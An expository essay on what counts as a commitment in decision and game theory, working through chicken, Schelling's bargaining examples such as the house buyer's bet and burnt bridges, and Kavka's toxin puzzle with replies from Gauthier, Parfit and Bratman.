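# What Counts as a Commitment in Decision and Game Theory

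## What the definition says and the game theory it needs

In decision theory and game theory, a commitment is something an agent does now that settles, or nearly settles, what will happen later. Signing a contract, paying a deposit, and burning the boats that would have carried an army home can all be commitments. Decision theory studies how a single agent should choose, and an agent deciding alone can usually assume that an extra option does no harm, because it can be left unused. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other people choose. Commitment interests theorists because an agent may do better with fewer options when other people are watching and adjust what they do to what they expect.

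The usual illustration is the game of chicken. Two drivers race towards each other. The first to swerve loses face, and if neither swerves, both may die. Each driver most wants to go straight while the other swerves, but would rather lose face than crash. If one driver pulls off the steering wheel, holds it out of the window for the other to see, and drops it, that car can no longer turn. The other driver can then only swerve or crash, and therefore swerves. John Michael writes in *The Philosophy and Psychology of Commitment* (2022) that the ploy forces the other driver to make the final decision. Chicken became a metaphor for nuclear confrontation during the Cold War, and an article in the New Statesman lists throwing out the wheel and pretending to be drunk as ways in which it could be rational to appear irrational. The important difference is that a driver who pretends to be drunk can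 still steer.

### The working definition

A commitment can be defined as a voluntary act in the present that makes some later action, by the agent or by others, highly likely, and does so robustly and legibly. This definition has five conditions and fits the case of the driver without a steering wheel.

The act must be voluntary. A driver whose steering wheel comes off by accident will go straight just as surely as one who removes it on purpose, and the other driver has just as much reason to swerve, but it would be odd to say the first driver had committed to anything. The act must also come before the later action, while other people still have time to respond to it.

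A commitment must make the later action highly likely, but that action need not be the agent's own. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, Schelling (1980) describes union officials who stir up their members before a wage negotiation until the officials could no longer prevent a strike. The members would be the ones to strike, but the officials made the strike likely.

The remaining conditions concern the quality of the guarantee. A guarantee is robust if it still holds when incentives, circumstances or other people's efforts work against it. Tying the steering wheel in place with string gives a guarantee that isn't robust, because a frightened driver could snap the string. A guarantee is legible if the observer, the person whose expectations the agent wants to change, can correctly recognise that it exists and how strong it is. If a driver throws the wheel out of the far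 window at night, the other driver doesn't see it and has no new reason to swerve.

All five can be disputed, and other definitions draw the line elsewhere. Michael summarises the game theorists' idea of commitment as a deliberate, discrete act by which an agent changes the payoffs of her own future options in order to convince somebody else of what she will do. He also quotes a shorter definition from Randolph Nesse, which begins "an act or signal that gives up options". Both definitions include a mechanism (changed payoffs or lost options) and a purpose (influencing someone). The working definition mentions only the result, so it is wider and leaves open whether an agent could make a later action highly likely without changing her options or incentives.

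Michael distinguishes the strategic use of the word "commitment" from two others. In the planning tradition, which follows the philosopher Bratman, commitment is the hold that an intention has over the person who forms it, firm enough to stop her reopening a question she has settled. In the obligation tradition, which grew out of the theory of speech acts, a commitment is a relation between people in which one has given an assurance, the other has acknowledged it, and the first now owes the second an action. In the strategic tradition, a commitment is a move by which one agent fixes her own future conduct to change what another agent does. "She is committed to it" can therefore mean that she has made up her mind, that she owes it to someone, or that she can no longer sensibly do otherwise, and an argument can easily shift from one of these meanings to another.

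### Payoffs, best replies and backward induction

A payoff is a number that stands for how much a player values an outcome. Chicken can have the following payoffs, with Ann's first in each pair and Ben's second.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| Ann swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Ann goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A best reply is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff against a particular choice by the other. If Ben swerves, Ann's best reply is to go straight, for 1 rather than 0. If Ben goes straight, her best reply is to swerve, for −1 rather than −10. In *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, Myerson (2009) explains a Nash equilibrium as a prediction of every player's strategy in which each strategy maximises that player's own expected payoff, given the strategies predicted for the others. Chicken has three Nash equilibria. In the first, Ann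 goes straight and Ben swerves. In the second, Ben goes straight and Ann swerves. In the third, each driver chooses at random, going straight with probability one in ten, and has an average payoff of −0.1. The payoffs give no reason to expect the equilibrium Ann prefers rather than the one Ben prefers, so each driver has a motive to influence beforehand which one is played.

Suppose Ann tries to influence the outcome by announcing that she will go straight whatever Ben does. If Ben believed her, he would swerve, and she would then be happy to keep her word. But she would want him to believe her even if she planned to swerve, and he can make the same announcement.

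The weakness is clearest when the drivers move in sequence. If Ben chooses first and cannot change his mind, and Ann sees his choice before responding, the standard technique for analysing the game is backward induction. *Game Theory* (Turocy and von Stengel, 2003) describes this as finding the best choice at each of the last moves, then taking those choices as given and working back towards the beginning. Here Ann moves last. If Ben has gone straight, she swerves, because −1 is better than −10. If Ben has swerved, she goes straight. Ben can work this out in advance, so he compares 1 for going straight with −1 for swerving, and goes straight. Ann then swerves and gets −1. Her announcement made no difference because it did not change any of the payoffs Ben used in his reasoning.

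Now suppose Ann throws away the wheel before Ben chooses. Ben gets −10 if he goes straight, because they will crash, and −1 if he swerves. He therefore swerves, and Ann gets 1 instead of −1. She gains by giving up her ability to swerve, even though she would have wanted to swerve if Ben had gone straight.

Schelling argues that a threat to do something that would hurt the person making it has no force unless that person can create or display incentives to carry it out when the time comes. In Schelling's own example, a driver keeps the wheel and speeds up until he cannot stop. Schelling compares this to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which considers who could still have prevented an accident after the other party no longer could. The committed driver has left that last chance to the other driver. Schelling's formal definition of commitment grew out of similar reasoning about bargaining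 over price.

Game theorists had mostly neglected the difficulty. Myerson recounts that in the 1950s they concentrated on models of what groups of players could guarantee themselves by cooperating. In 1964, Reinhard Selten remarked that this approach had assumed away the problem of how people commit themselves to promises and threats, and he credited Schelling with raising it. Selten later helped develop the analysis of games with moves in sequence, where a plan has to make sense at every point where a player might have to act on it.

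### Three probabilities

To keep the conditions apart, let X be the later action, p₁ the probability of X if the agent performs the present act, and p₀ the probability of X if she does not. Let q be the observer's estimate of the probability of X after seeing whatever there is to see.

In the version of chicken where Ben moves first, let X be Ann's going straight even though Ben has done so. Without the act, p₀ is about zero, since she would swerve. Once she has thrown her steering wheel out of the car, p₁ is close to 1, and if Ben saw her do it, q is also close to 1. An act makes X highly likely when p₁ is high and well above p₀. The guarantee is robust when p₁ stays high under pressure, legible when q is close to p₁, and credible when q is high, whether or not a high q is justified. In a successful bluff, q is high but p₁ is low.

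The comparison with p₀ matters because some announcements look like commitments but are not. Schelling gives the example of a firm that threatens to cut its price if a competitor does. If the firm would want to match the cut anyway, it is only communicating incentives it already has. Both p₀ and p₁ are high, and the announcement changes only q.

p₁ and p₀ must also describe the same agent with and without the act, rather than two kinds of people. Drivers who throw away their steering wheels may be reckless drivers who would have gone straight anyway, and an observer who sees a driver do this could reasonably raise q for that reason alone. Pretending to be drunk works only in this way, by giving the observer false evidence about what sort of driver is coming. It doesn't change the driver's options.

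A threat, as Dixit, McAdams and Skeath (2023) define it in a paper on the Cuban missile crisis, is a response rule in which the threatened action harms both the player who makes the threat and its target. If a threat works, nobody carries it out, so for threats, p₁ must be the probability that the agent would act if the occasion arose. This can be near 1 even for an action that never happens. Schelling noticed that the more certain the fulfilment of a threat would be, the less likely it is ever to take place. A strategic promise is the corresponding commitment to reward, which the agent does have to carry out if it succeeds.

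### How likely is likely enough

"Highly likely" is vague, but we can use game theory to work out how likely an action must be before the observer should respond to it. In the ordinary game, the drivers choose at the same moment. Let q be Ben's estimate of the chance that Ann goes straight. If he swerves, he gets −1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of −q. If he goes straight, he gets −10 with probability q and 1 otherwise, an average of 1 − 11q. Swerving is better when 10q exceeds 1, so Ben should swerve if he thinks there is more than a 10% chance that Ann will go straight.

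A lender faces a very different calculation. She hands over 100 and will get back either 110 or nothing. If q is her estimate of the chance of repayment, she expects 110q, and the loan is worth making only if that is more than 100. She needs q to be above 100/110, or about 91%. (This treats her as caring only about the average return. A lender who dislikes risk would need more.)

Both results come from one formula. Let b be what the observer gains by going along with the commitment if X happens, and c what going along costs her if X does not happen, each measured against ignoring it. She should go along when qb is greater than (1 − q)c, which is to say when

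q > c / (b + c).

For Ben, swerving saves 9 if Ann goes straight and loses 1 if she does not, so the threshold is 1/10. For the lender, lending earns 10 if the borrower repays and loses 100 if he does not, so the threshold is 100/110, or about 91%. "Highly likely" therefore cannot mean the same probability in both cases. The threshold also changes with the payoffs within each case. If the borrower agrees to repay 150, the lender's threshold falls to 67%, which helps explain why people with a poor repayment record pay more interest. If each driver loses 1,000 in a crash instead of 10, Ben's threshold for swerving falls to one in a thousand.

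As that last figure suggests, a larger threat lowers the q that is needed, but it may also lower the q that the threatener gets. Schelling partly accepts the idea that a sufficiently terrible threat hardly needs a commitment behind it, since a threat that succeeds never has to be carried out, however large it is. But he adds that a threat's size can make it less credible, because the target may find the threatened act too awful to be real.

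The working definition has a further difficulty. Suppose that Ann, left to herself, would go straight 11% of the time, and Ben knows it. He should swerve, yet hardly anyone would call Ann committed to going straight, since she would give way 89% of the time. Being likely enough to change the observer's choice is therefore a different test from being highly likely, and in chicken it is much easier to pass. With the loan the two tests nearly coincide, and people seem to have cases like the loan in mind when they ordinarily talk about commitment.

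### Devices that do the binding

An agent who wants to raise p₁ usually needs an arrangement for doing so, called a commitment device. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), a research agenda on how people and AI systems might cooperate, sorts these devices in two ways that apply equally well to humans.

The first distinction is between hard devices, which remove options, and soft devices, which leave options open but change the incentives for taking them. Throwing away the steering wheel is a hard device. A penalty for breaking one's word is a soft one, and it works only if it is large enough. Suppose that Ben moves first, and that Ann keeps her wheel but arranges to forfeit a sum F if she swerves. If Ben goes straight, she gets −1 − F for swerving and −10 for crashing, so the forfeit binds her only if F is greater than 9. If F is 5, she still swerves, Ben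 knows that she will, and she ends up with −6 instead of the −1 she would have got without the forfeit. A soft device is more robust the further the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking one's word. A hard device does not depend on that margin, but it cannot be undone if the other player fails to see it.

Most everyday commitment devices are soft. A contract penalizes non-performance, and Michael notes that where a contract is impractical, people often stake their reputations by making the commitment public. Sometimes neither works, as in a case Michael takes from Schelling. A kidnapper is willing to release his captive but fears that the captive will testify. A contract is useless to him, since only the courts he wants to avoid could enforce it. Instead, the captive can confess to a crime of his own and give the kidnapper the evidence. The captive then no longer wants to go to the police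 after his release, although he still can.

The second distinction concerns who has to agree. One agent can put a unilateral device into effect alone, as the driver does with the wheel, while a multilateral device needs the consent of several agents, the standard example being a legal contract. Dafoe and colleagues think that the most accessible commitments are unilateral and unconditional, because they require only some means of shaping one's own options or incentives. They think the most common is to take a step that is hard to reverse, and they give the example of an anchor tenant, a large business whose early arrival in a new development changes what everyone else expects of the development. Conditional commitments, which tie an agent's action to what others do, are harder to construct but can achieve more.

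### What the observer believes

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on what may go wrong when many AI systems interact, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give a more recent definition that explicitly includes belief. They write that an actor makes a commitment by binding itself to a course of action, so that reneging would be impossible or would cost it significantly. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. The first part of the definition concerns p₁ and covers both hard devices ("impossible") and soft ones ("cost"). The second part concerns only q.

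Read strictly, the definition excludes a pure bluff, since a bluffer has not bound himself to anything. But it includes a commitment that is too weak to make someone follow through. Ann's forfeit of 5 is a significant cost, and if Ben wrongly thinks it is large enough to keep her on course, her commitment is credible even though she will swerve. The same kind of mistake can ruin the lender. If she estimates a 95% chance of repayment when it is really 50%, she lends and gets back an average of 55 for every 100. The working definition therefore requires legibility, not just credibility, because the observer's estimate should be correct as well as high.

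In *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, Leskelä goes further and defines commitment ability solely in terms of accuracy, as an agent's ability to give others a model of its future behaviour that matches its own model of itself. She acknowledges that this departs from the usual meaning. Under her definition, but not the usual one, a borrower whom everyone correctly rates as 60% likely to repay has excellent commitment ability, even though he has done nothing to make repayment likely and no lender should lend to him at 10% interest. Her definition captures legibility well, but it leaves out what an agent does to raise p₁.

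The parties may be unable to judge a commitment's strength accurately. Schelling observed that in real negotiations neither side is entirely clear how strong a commitment is, including the side that made it. Observers also consider more than capability. Herman Kahn, the nuclear strategist, wrote in a passage reproduced by the Hudson Institute that deterrence has much to do with the other side's estimates of one's determination. He thought that early in the nuclear era, British forces could probably have done more damage to the Soviet Union than Soviet forces could have done to the United States. But he was reasonably sure that the Soviets did not worry much about the British, while the Americans worried a great deal about the Soviets.

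## A house buyer who bets against himself

A buyer wants a house that is worth $20,000 to him, and the seller knows it. The buyer would like to pay $16,000. He can say that this is his final offer, but the seller has little reason to believe him, since the buyer would still gain $2,000 by paying $18,000. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) proposes that the buyer convince the seller by making the claim true. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000 for the house, and he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more. He then shows the seller the bet.

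Without the bet, the buyer's gain is $20,000 minus the price. If he has made the bet and pays more than $16,000 for the house, he also loses the forfeit. If he doesn't buy the house, he gains and loses nothing.

| Price | Gain with no bet | Gain with a $5,000 forfeit | Gain with a $3,000 forfeit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $16,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 |
| $16,500 | $3,500 | −$1,500 | $500 |
| $17,000 | $3,000 | −$2,000 | $0 |
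| $18,000 | $2,000 | −$3,000 | −$1,000 |
| $20,000 | $0 | −$5,000 | −$3,000 |

With $5,000 at stake, the buyer would lose more than $1,000 by buying at any price above $16,000, so he would rather go without the house. This leaves the seller to choose between $16,000 and no sale.

A forfeit of $3,000 is too small because the buyer still gains by buying at any price below $17,000. A seller who understands the bet can hold out for almost that much. The buyer would then pay nearly $17,000 to the seller and $3,000 to the third party, leaving him with almost none of the $4,000 he hoped to gain, and he could have done better by ordinary haggling. If V is the value of the house to the buyer, L the limit he names and F the forfeit, the most he will pay the seller is L or V − F, whichever is higher. The bet therefore holds the price at L only if F is at least V − L, which is $4,000 here.

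Schelling, in *The Strategy of Conflict*, points out that the available penalties can also determine who is able to make a threat. In one of his games, one player needs a penalty of more than 3 to bind herself and the other needs more than 4. If the only penalty available is 3.5, only the first player can use it.

### What the buyer gives up

Schelling defines these tactics as involving "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice". The bet is voluntary, but it is harder to see what freedom the buyer has sacrificed. He still has every option he had before, including paying $18,000 for the house, though that would now cost him $23,000 in total. The bet is a soft device, and Schelling says that it changes the buyer's "true incentive".

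Schelling's later descriptions of commitment fit the example better. *The Strategy of Conflict* includes moves that remove an option, moves that hand the final decision to someone with a motive to carry it out, and moves that only lower one's own payoff from backing down. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, he writes that a country can make its threats believable by getting into a position where it cannot help reacting, or where not reacting would do it overwhelming harm.

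The word "irreversible" could mean that the buyer cannot avoid the later action, or that he cannot undo the arrangement that binds him. The bet is meant to be irreversible only in the second sense, though the arrangement only has to last until the seller decides. Schelling gives the example of a company's agent whose directors have authorised him to pay up to $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. The directors can eventually raise the limit, but that does not help a seller who needs the money this month.

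Undoing the arrangement during that time doesn't have to be impossible either, as long as it would cost more than anyone would gain by it. "Irreversible" is therefore too strong for a general definition, and "robust" is closer to what the example requires. The harder the bet is to cancel, the more robust it is.

### Paying for a release

Schelling noticed that the seller might be able to get the bet cancelled. The third party collects $5,000 only if the buyer pays more than $16,000, which the bet makes very unlikely. The seller can offer the third party $500 to release the buyer, and say that otherwise the house will sell for $16,000. The third party then chooses between $500 and nothing. If he accepts, the buyer is willing to pay up to $20,000 again. If the buyer and seller settle on $18,000, the seller ends up with $17,500 after paying for the release, instead of $16,000. The third party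 might hold out for more than $500, but at that price any payment below $2,000 would leave both him and the seller better off.

This is renegotiation, in which people who can release someone from a binding arrangement agree to do so. It is possible here because the forfeit is what Schelling calls a "transfer cost" rather than a "real cost". The $5,000 would pass from the buyer to the third party, so the three together would lose nothing. If all three can negotiate, the range of possible prices is the same as it was before the bet. The buyer has to hope the third party will be harder to reach than he is, or less willing to give in.

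One reply is to choose a third party who is hard to reach. If finding him would cost the seller $2,500 and a release would raise the price by only $2,000, the seller won't look for him. To that extent, Schelling says, the buyer's commitment is truly irrevocable.

The buyer could also bet with many people. Suppose he owes $100 to each of fifty bettors if he pays more than $16,000. The seller gains nothing by persuading the first ten to release the buyer, because the remaining $4,000 forfeit is still enough to keep the price at $16,000. Each further release raises the most the buyer will pay by $100, so all fifty releases could raise the price by at most $4,000, or $80 per bettor. If finding and persuading each bettor costs more than $80, the seller should leave the bets alone.

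Schelling's remaining suggestion is to use a firm that specialises in holding such claims and has a reputation for never renegotiating. An ordinary third party would gain by accepting $500, but the firm would lose future customers, who pay it because it refuses such offers. This solution relies on a second commitment, since the buyer's bet is only as strong as the firm's concern for its reputation.

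The seller may not need a release if the bet is loosely worded. If it covers only the price of the house, he could sell the house for $16,000 and the curtains for $2,000. Schelling describes a similar problem in wage negotiations. A union that has committed to a particular wage can accept fringe benefits instead, if nobody can easily convert them into a wage figure. This gives the union a way out but weakens its original commitment.

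### Letters that cross in the post

The seller may be able to bind himself too. Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. The buyer could say "$16,000, cross my heart", or the seller could say "$19,000, cross my heart". Whoever speaks first wins, because the other can then only accept the offer or refuse it.

Now suppose they bargain by letter, and an offer becomes binding when its author signs it, before the other person can know about it. The buyer signs a letter offering $16,000 while the seller's letter demanding $19,000 is already in the post. Their commitments are incompatible, so there is no sale, although both would have preferred a sale at many of the prices in between.

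Schelling gives no figure for what the house is worth to the seller. If it is $15,000, a sale creates $5,000 for the two of them to share. Suppose they agree on $17,500 if neither signs.

| | Seller signs | Seller does not sign |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer signs | $0, $0 | $4,000, $1,000 |
| Buyer does not sign | $1,000, $4,000 | $2,500, $2,500 |

The buyer's gain comes first in each pair. If r is his estimate of the chance that the seller signs, signing gives him an average of $4,000(1 − r), and holding back gives him $2,500(1 − r) + $1,000r. He should sign if r is below 60%. The game has the same structure as chicken, with an equilibrium in which each signs with probability 60%. The sale then fails 36% of the time because both have signed, and each gains an average of only $1,600. Each would have gained $2,500 if neither could bind himself.

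In such a situation, being out of reach can help. Schelling points out that someone who cannot receive letters cannot be deterred by news that the other side has already signed. If the other side knows this, it has to hold back from signing to avoid a stalemate.

In more recent models, too, the power to commit can leave both parties worse off. Pei (2025), in *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining*, studies players who can pay to commit themselves to demanding a particular share of a surplus. If their demands are incompatible, both get nothing for that period. When they bargain only once, any player who commits in equilibrium demands the whole surplus. But if they bargain repeatedly and each agreement becomes the status quo for the next negotiation, there are equilibria in which sufficiently patient players do almost as well as possible, provided that commitment costs very little.

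The order of commitments can also matter. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) examines games in which an informed player sends a message to another player, who then acts. In one example, the players' total welfare is 6 in every equilibrium without commitments. When both can commit simultaneously to making payments or burning money, one equilibrium gives them a total of at most 5. If the sender commits first, the players regain the guarantee that holds when only the sender can commit.

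### Binding oneself through other people

Schelling recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he first thought of negotiators tying their own hands when he was a graduate student, and then kept seeing them do it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations. Fontaine (2024), in *Commitment, Cold War, and the battles of the self*, argues that negotiations over foreign aid motivated Schelling's 1956 essay more than the conflict with the Soviet Union did. Much of that bargaining was between allies, and the negotiators were acting on behalf of other people.

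Schelling's union leaders show how a negotiator can use the people he represents. They want a wage of $2 and expect management to offer $1.60. Before the talks, they persuade their members that the firm can afford $2, and perhaps that any negotiator who gets less must be incompetent. The leaders then can't settle for $1.80, even if they want to, because the members would strike or replace them.

The working definition covers the members' strike because it includes later actions "by others". But that phrase could also cover the seller's acceptance of $16,000, which the house buyer's bet makes highly likely, and it would be strange to say that the buyer had committed himself to the seller's acceptance. The members' strike is part of the guarantee that the leaders present to the management, whereas the seller's acceptance is the response that the buyer's guarantee is meant to produce.

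Fixed instructions can bind a negotiator even when the people he represents don't have strong feelings. Schelling notes that if American officials are free to make the best deal they can over foreign aid, other governments may expect them to give way rather than let the talks fail. If a law limits what the officials can accept, and Congress clearly won't meet in time to change it, their position is much firmer. Congress has the same role as the third party who is too far away to cancel the buyer's bet.

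A delegate may also have different incentives from the person who appoints him. A driver who threatens to sue over a minor accident may not seem serious, because a lawsuit would cost him more than it is worth. His insurance company has a reputation to protect in later cases, so its threat is more believable. But delegates can also be too eager to settle, like the agents Schelling mentions whose pay depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms.

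Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, gives the example of a president who leaves approval of a treaty to a more hawkish Congress and can then tell the other side that it must concede more. He warns that a leader used to totalitarian government may not believe that Congress constrains the president. If the constraint is real, the president may be unable to make the concession that would save the talks.

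### Threats, promises and warnings

Schelling suggests using the word "threat" only when a person says he will do something that he would clearly prefer not to do when the time comes. If he would want to do it anyway, he is giving a warning. Telling a trespasser that you will call the police is usually a warning, while telling him that you will shoot him is a threat. An assurance is the friendly equivalent of a warning. A seller who intends to clear out the attic for his own reasons gives the buyer an assurance when he mentions it. If he says he will repair the roof after the buyer has paid, even though he would rather keep the money, he is making a strategic promise.

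Warnings and assurances only need to be believed, because the speaker already has a reason to act, whereas threats and strategic promises need a commitment to provide that reason. The seller who told the third party that he would sell for $16,000 unless there was a release was giving a warning, because he could not have got a better price without one.

A commitment can turn an otherwise empty threat into a warning. Before making the bet, the buyer would have lost $2,000 by refusing a price of $18,000. After making it, he avoids a $3,000 loss by refusing. When he tells the seller that he won't pay $18,000, he is then only reporting his incentives. Schelling describes threats in general as having these two stages, first an act that changes the incentives and then a message that is in effect a warning.

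Shavell and Spier (2002), in *Threats Without Binding Commitment*, ask what threats can achieve if the first stage is impossible. In their model, a person demands money but cannot bind himself to carry out his threat if the victim refuses, or to drop it if the victim pays. If carrying out the threat would leave him worse off, he cannot extract any money. If he would benefit from carrying it out, his success depends on whether he can repeat the threat after the victim has paid. A victim who expects another demand has less reason to meet the first one, so a successful threat often needs to come with a promise.

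Threats and promises also differ in who should be able to cancel them. The buyer's bet would be useless if the seller could release him from it, because the seller would do so immediately. But a lender can safely have the power to release a borrower from a promise to repay, since the promise exists for the lender's benefit. Schelling observes that the law gives corporations a "right" to be sued. Without it, a corporation could not make a promise that a lender could enforce, so it would have difficulty borrowing money.

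### Xenophon's ravine

Fileva (2012), in *T. Shelling. Strategies of Commitment and Other Essays*, quotes Schelling as saying that Xenophon, the Greek soldier and writer, had anticipated his ideas about commitment by at least 2,400 years. In *Anabasis*, Xenophon describes how a Greek army on its way home from Persia came to a large ravine with enemy troops on the other side. Sophaenetus, the oldest of the generals, thought crossing it was out of the question. Xenophon argued that having a ravine behind them would be an advantage. He wanted the enemy to think every road was easy, so that they would retreat, and the Greeks to see from their position that "there is no safety for us except in victory".

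The Greeks could cross the ravine with difficulty, so it would make retreat harder but not impossible, much as the forfeit makes a high price more costly for the house buyer without ruling it out. But it is unclear how much difference the ravine made, because Xenophon also argued that the enemy would pursue the Greeks if they turned back, and that even if they reached the sea they would have no ships and no food. If he was right, they already had to fight, and in his speech he was mainly warning his own side about their position.

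Burning a usable bridge is a clearer case of commitment, because the army could have retreated before burning it. Schelling explains that an enemy who expects an army to run may keep advancing as long as the bridge is there. Once the bridge is gone, the enemy has to decide whether to attack an army that can only fight. Slantchev analyses a crisis with the same structure as chicken, in which burning a bridge has the same effect as throwing away the steering wheel.

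The same reasoning suggests that an army should not destroy the bridges its enemy could retreat across. Slantchev thinks the Trojans in the *Iliad* made this mistake when they tried to burn the Greek ships, since the Greeks would then have had no way to go home.

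## Intending to drink a toxin: why an intention is not yet a commitment

The house buyer who bet against himself and the army that burnt its bridge both made backing down worse for themselves. It would be easier just to decide, without changing anything else. In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagined an offer to pay someone just for forming an intention, and argued that a rational person would find it very hard to collect the money.

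A billionaire places a vial of toxin in front of Clara. If she drinks it, she will be painfully ill for a day, with no danger to her life and no lasting effects. He will pay her $1 million if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink the toxin tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner, which she has no doubt is accurate, will detect whether she has the intention. If she does, the money will be in her account by 10 a.m. tomorrow, and she can keep it even if she then changes her mind and doesn't drink.

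The contract forbids outside help, so Clara may not arrange a penalty for failing to drink, hire a hypnotist to implant the intention, or make herself forget the relevant facts. She also has no evidence that drinking brings the money, because either nobody has received the offer before or past winners drank less often than past losers.

Suppose that a day of illness is as bad for Clara as losing $10,000. She would happily be ill for $1 million. But by tomorrow afternoon the billionaire will have paid her or not, and drinking can't change that. She will be choosing between a loss of $10,000 and no loss, so she won't drink. She can work this out tonight, by the same backward induction that the drivers used in chicken. And she can't intend to drink while planning not to. At most, as Kavka puts it, she intends to intend. So the scanner detects no intention to drink at midnight, and she misses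 a deal that would have left her $990,000 better off.

Changing her mind after midnight would not cost Clara the prize. The trouble is that she can't plan to change it.

Clara cannot bluff because the scanner is perfectly accurate. Wapner (2024) models the offer with a fallible lie detector instead, and reports that estimates of the accuracy of real methods range from 70% to 80%. If a detector catches 80% of liars, Clara can falsely say that she intends to drink and expect an average of $200,000 without drinking the toxin. With a perfect scanner, the same lie earns her nothing, so she gets the money only if she can actually form the intention.

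### Whether she should drink

Kavka's own explanation is that intentions are dispositions to act, and that people base them on reasons for acting. If an intention were an order that one gave oneself, Clara could give the order at midnight. She has a strong reason to intend to drink, but she has no reason to drink, and that makes it hard for her to form the intention. Kavka compares intentions to beliefs, which people can't choose at will because evidence constrains them. Reasons for action constrain intentions in a similar way.

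This explains Clara's difficulty if her reasons for drinking can come only from what drinking will do for her. In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) rejects that assumption. He thinks that a person who always judges each act by its consequences from that moment on reasons badly, because she will sometimes do worse than she could. He proposes that she should instead carry out a plan if she expects to be better off by doing so than if she had never bound herself to any such plan.

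Clara passes this test easily. She gains $990,000 if she forms the intention and drinks, and nothing if she never forms it. Intending to drink and then not drinking would bring her the full $1 million, but she can't choose that combination at midnight. Gauthier concludes that she should drink, and that knowing this lets her form the intention.

The test allows people to abandon some plans. Someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", forgetting that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview, may break his word because he would have done better to promise nothing. But someone who offers $100 for an object he could have had for $50 should still pay, provided it is worth $100 to him. Carrying out a failed threat leaves the threatener worse off than if he had never made it, so a person who reasons this way seems unable to threaten sincerely at all. Gauthier recognises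 this as a difficulty for his account.

Gauthier also argues from a physical device. Suppose the billionaire would accept, as proof of intention, that Clara had herself strapped to a couch overnight, with a tube in her mouth and a timer set to release the toxin. She would be sensible to agree. He says it must then be sensible simply to make up her mind to drink, which gets her the money without the miserable night. But the straps leave her with nothing to decide in the morning, whereas if she has only made up her mind, she still has to pick up the vial. The example shows that it would be worth a great deal to her to be certain to drink, but not that she has a reason to drink once the money is in the bank.

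Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, makes a similar objection with an example in which one man on a desert island regularly threatens to explode a bomb to enslave another. The second man makes himself ignore threats, since anyone who knows he does so should have no reason to threaten him. In a momentary lapse, the first man threatens to kill them both unless he is given a coconut. If it is always rational to act on a disposition that it was rational to acquire, the second man should refuse and die. Parfit reports that Gauthier once accepted this conclusion and later revised his view. The 1994 test avoids it, because being blown up is worse than never having acquired the disposition. But the test still requires Clara to make herself ill because of a comparison with a past in which she had no plan, and she can't return to that past.

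Another proposal is that Clara's intention could count as a promise to herself. Levy, in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, rejects both this argument and Gauthier's, and denies that a good reason to intend to drink becomes a good reason to drink. A self-promise is weak because the person who made it can also cancel it. Kavka allows that it might help someone who takes pride in never releasing herself from such promises.

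### What intentions do

Even if Clara can't win the money, ordinary intentions clearly serve a purpose. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that people form intentions about the future, instead of waiting and deciding when the time comes, because deliberation takes time and because they need to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later activities.

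His example is an intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. It settles whether he will go, raises the problem of how to reach the airport, and limits the solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine, because he has arranged to meet an old friend then. An intention also resists reconsideration. If he has decided to go to the theatre and finds that the tickets cost a little more than he expected, he may go in anyway, even though he would have chosen a concert had he known the price, because reconsidering would take effort and might upset other plans.

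This kind of stability can raise the probability of an action without changing its payoff or removing any alternative. But Bratman holds that a person should reconsider her plan if she would obviously do better to drop it, even allowing for the trouble of rethinking it, unless she has some reason to distrust her own judgment. By tomorrow afternoon, it will be obvious to Clara that she would do better to drop her plan to drink the toxin.

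The philosopher Edward McClennen disagreed. He recommended "resolute choice", following through on such plans because people with a policy of following through do better. Bratman replies that someone who adopts a policy for the sake of its results can't reasonably ignore the results when following it would plainly be a mistake. He suspects that the designer of an artificial planner, however, can install whichever policy works best overall without having to defend each action that follows from it.

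Temptation makes this harder to apply. In Bratman (2005), *Personal Rules and Rational Willpower*, a diner who wants to work after dinner has a rule of drinking only one glass of wine. When someone offers her a second glass, she briefly thinks that drinking it would be better, just this once. If she should always drop a plan that seems worse at the time, the rule is useless. Bratman's solution is to consider how she will feel afterwards, when she will regret the second glass if she drank it and be glad if she refused it. Bratman (2017), *A Planning Agent's Self-Governance Over Time*, uses this to distinguish her from the toxin drinker, who he assumes would later regret drinking the toxin.

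Most people would probably feel that way about the toxin. It may not convince someone who accepts Gauthier's view, since she could look back on the episode, including the illness, and be pleased that she was the sort of person who could earn $990,000 from it.

### Choice with commitment

Cohen and Levesque (1990), in *Intention is choice with commitment*, built on Bratman's work to develop a logic of intention. They wanted it to provide both specifications for artificial agents and an approximate theory of human action. Their central concept is the "persistent goal", which Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate formally. An agent has a persistent goal that something be true if she has chosen that it will be true later, believes that it isn't true now, and will keep that choice at least until she believes that it has come true or never will.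 She intends an action if she has a persistent goal of having done it immediately after believing that she was about to do it.

If Clara had such a goal at midnight, she would drink. Getting the money would not release her, because she would not yet have drunk the toxin and would know she still could. The definition describes how firmly she would hold the goal, but it doesn't explain how she could come to have it when she knows she will have no reason to act on it.

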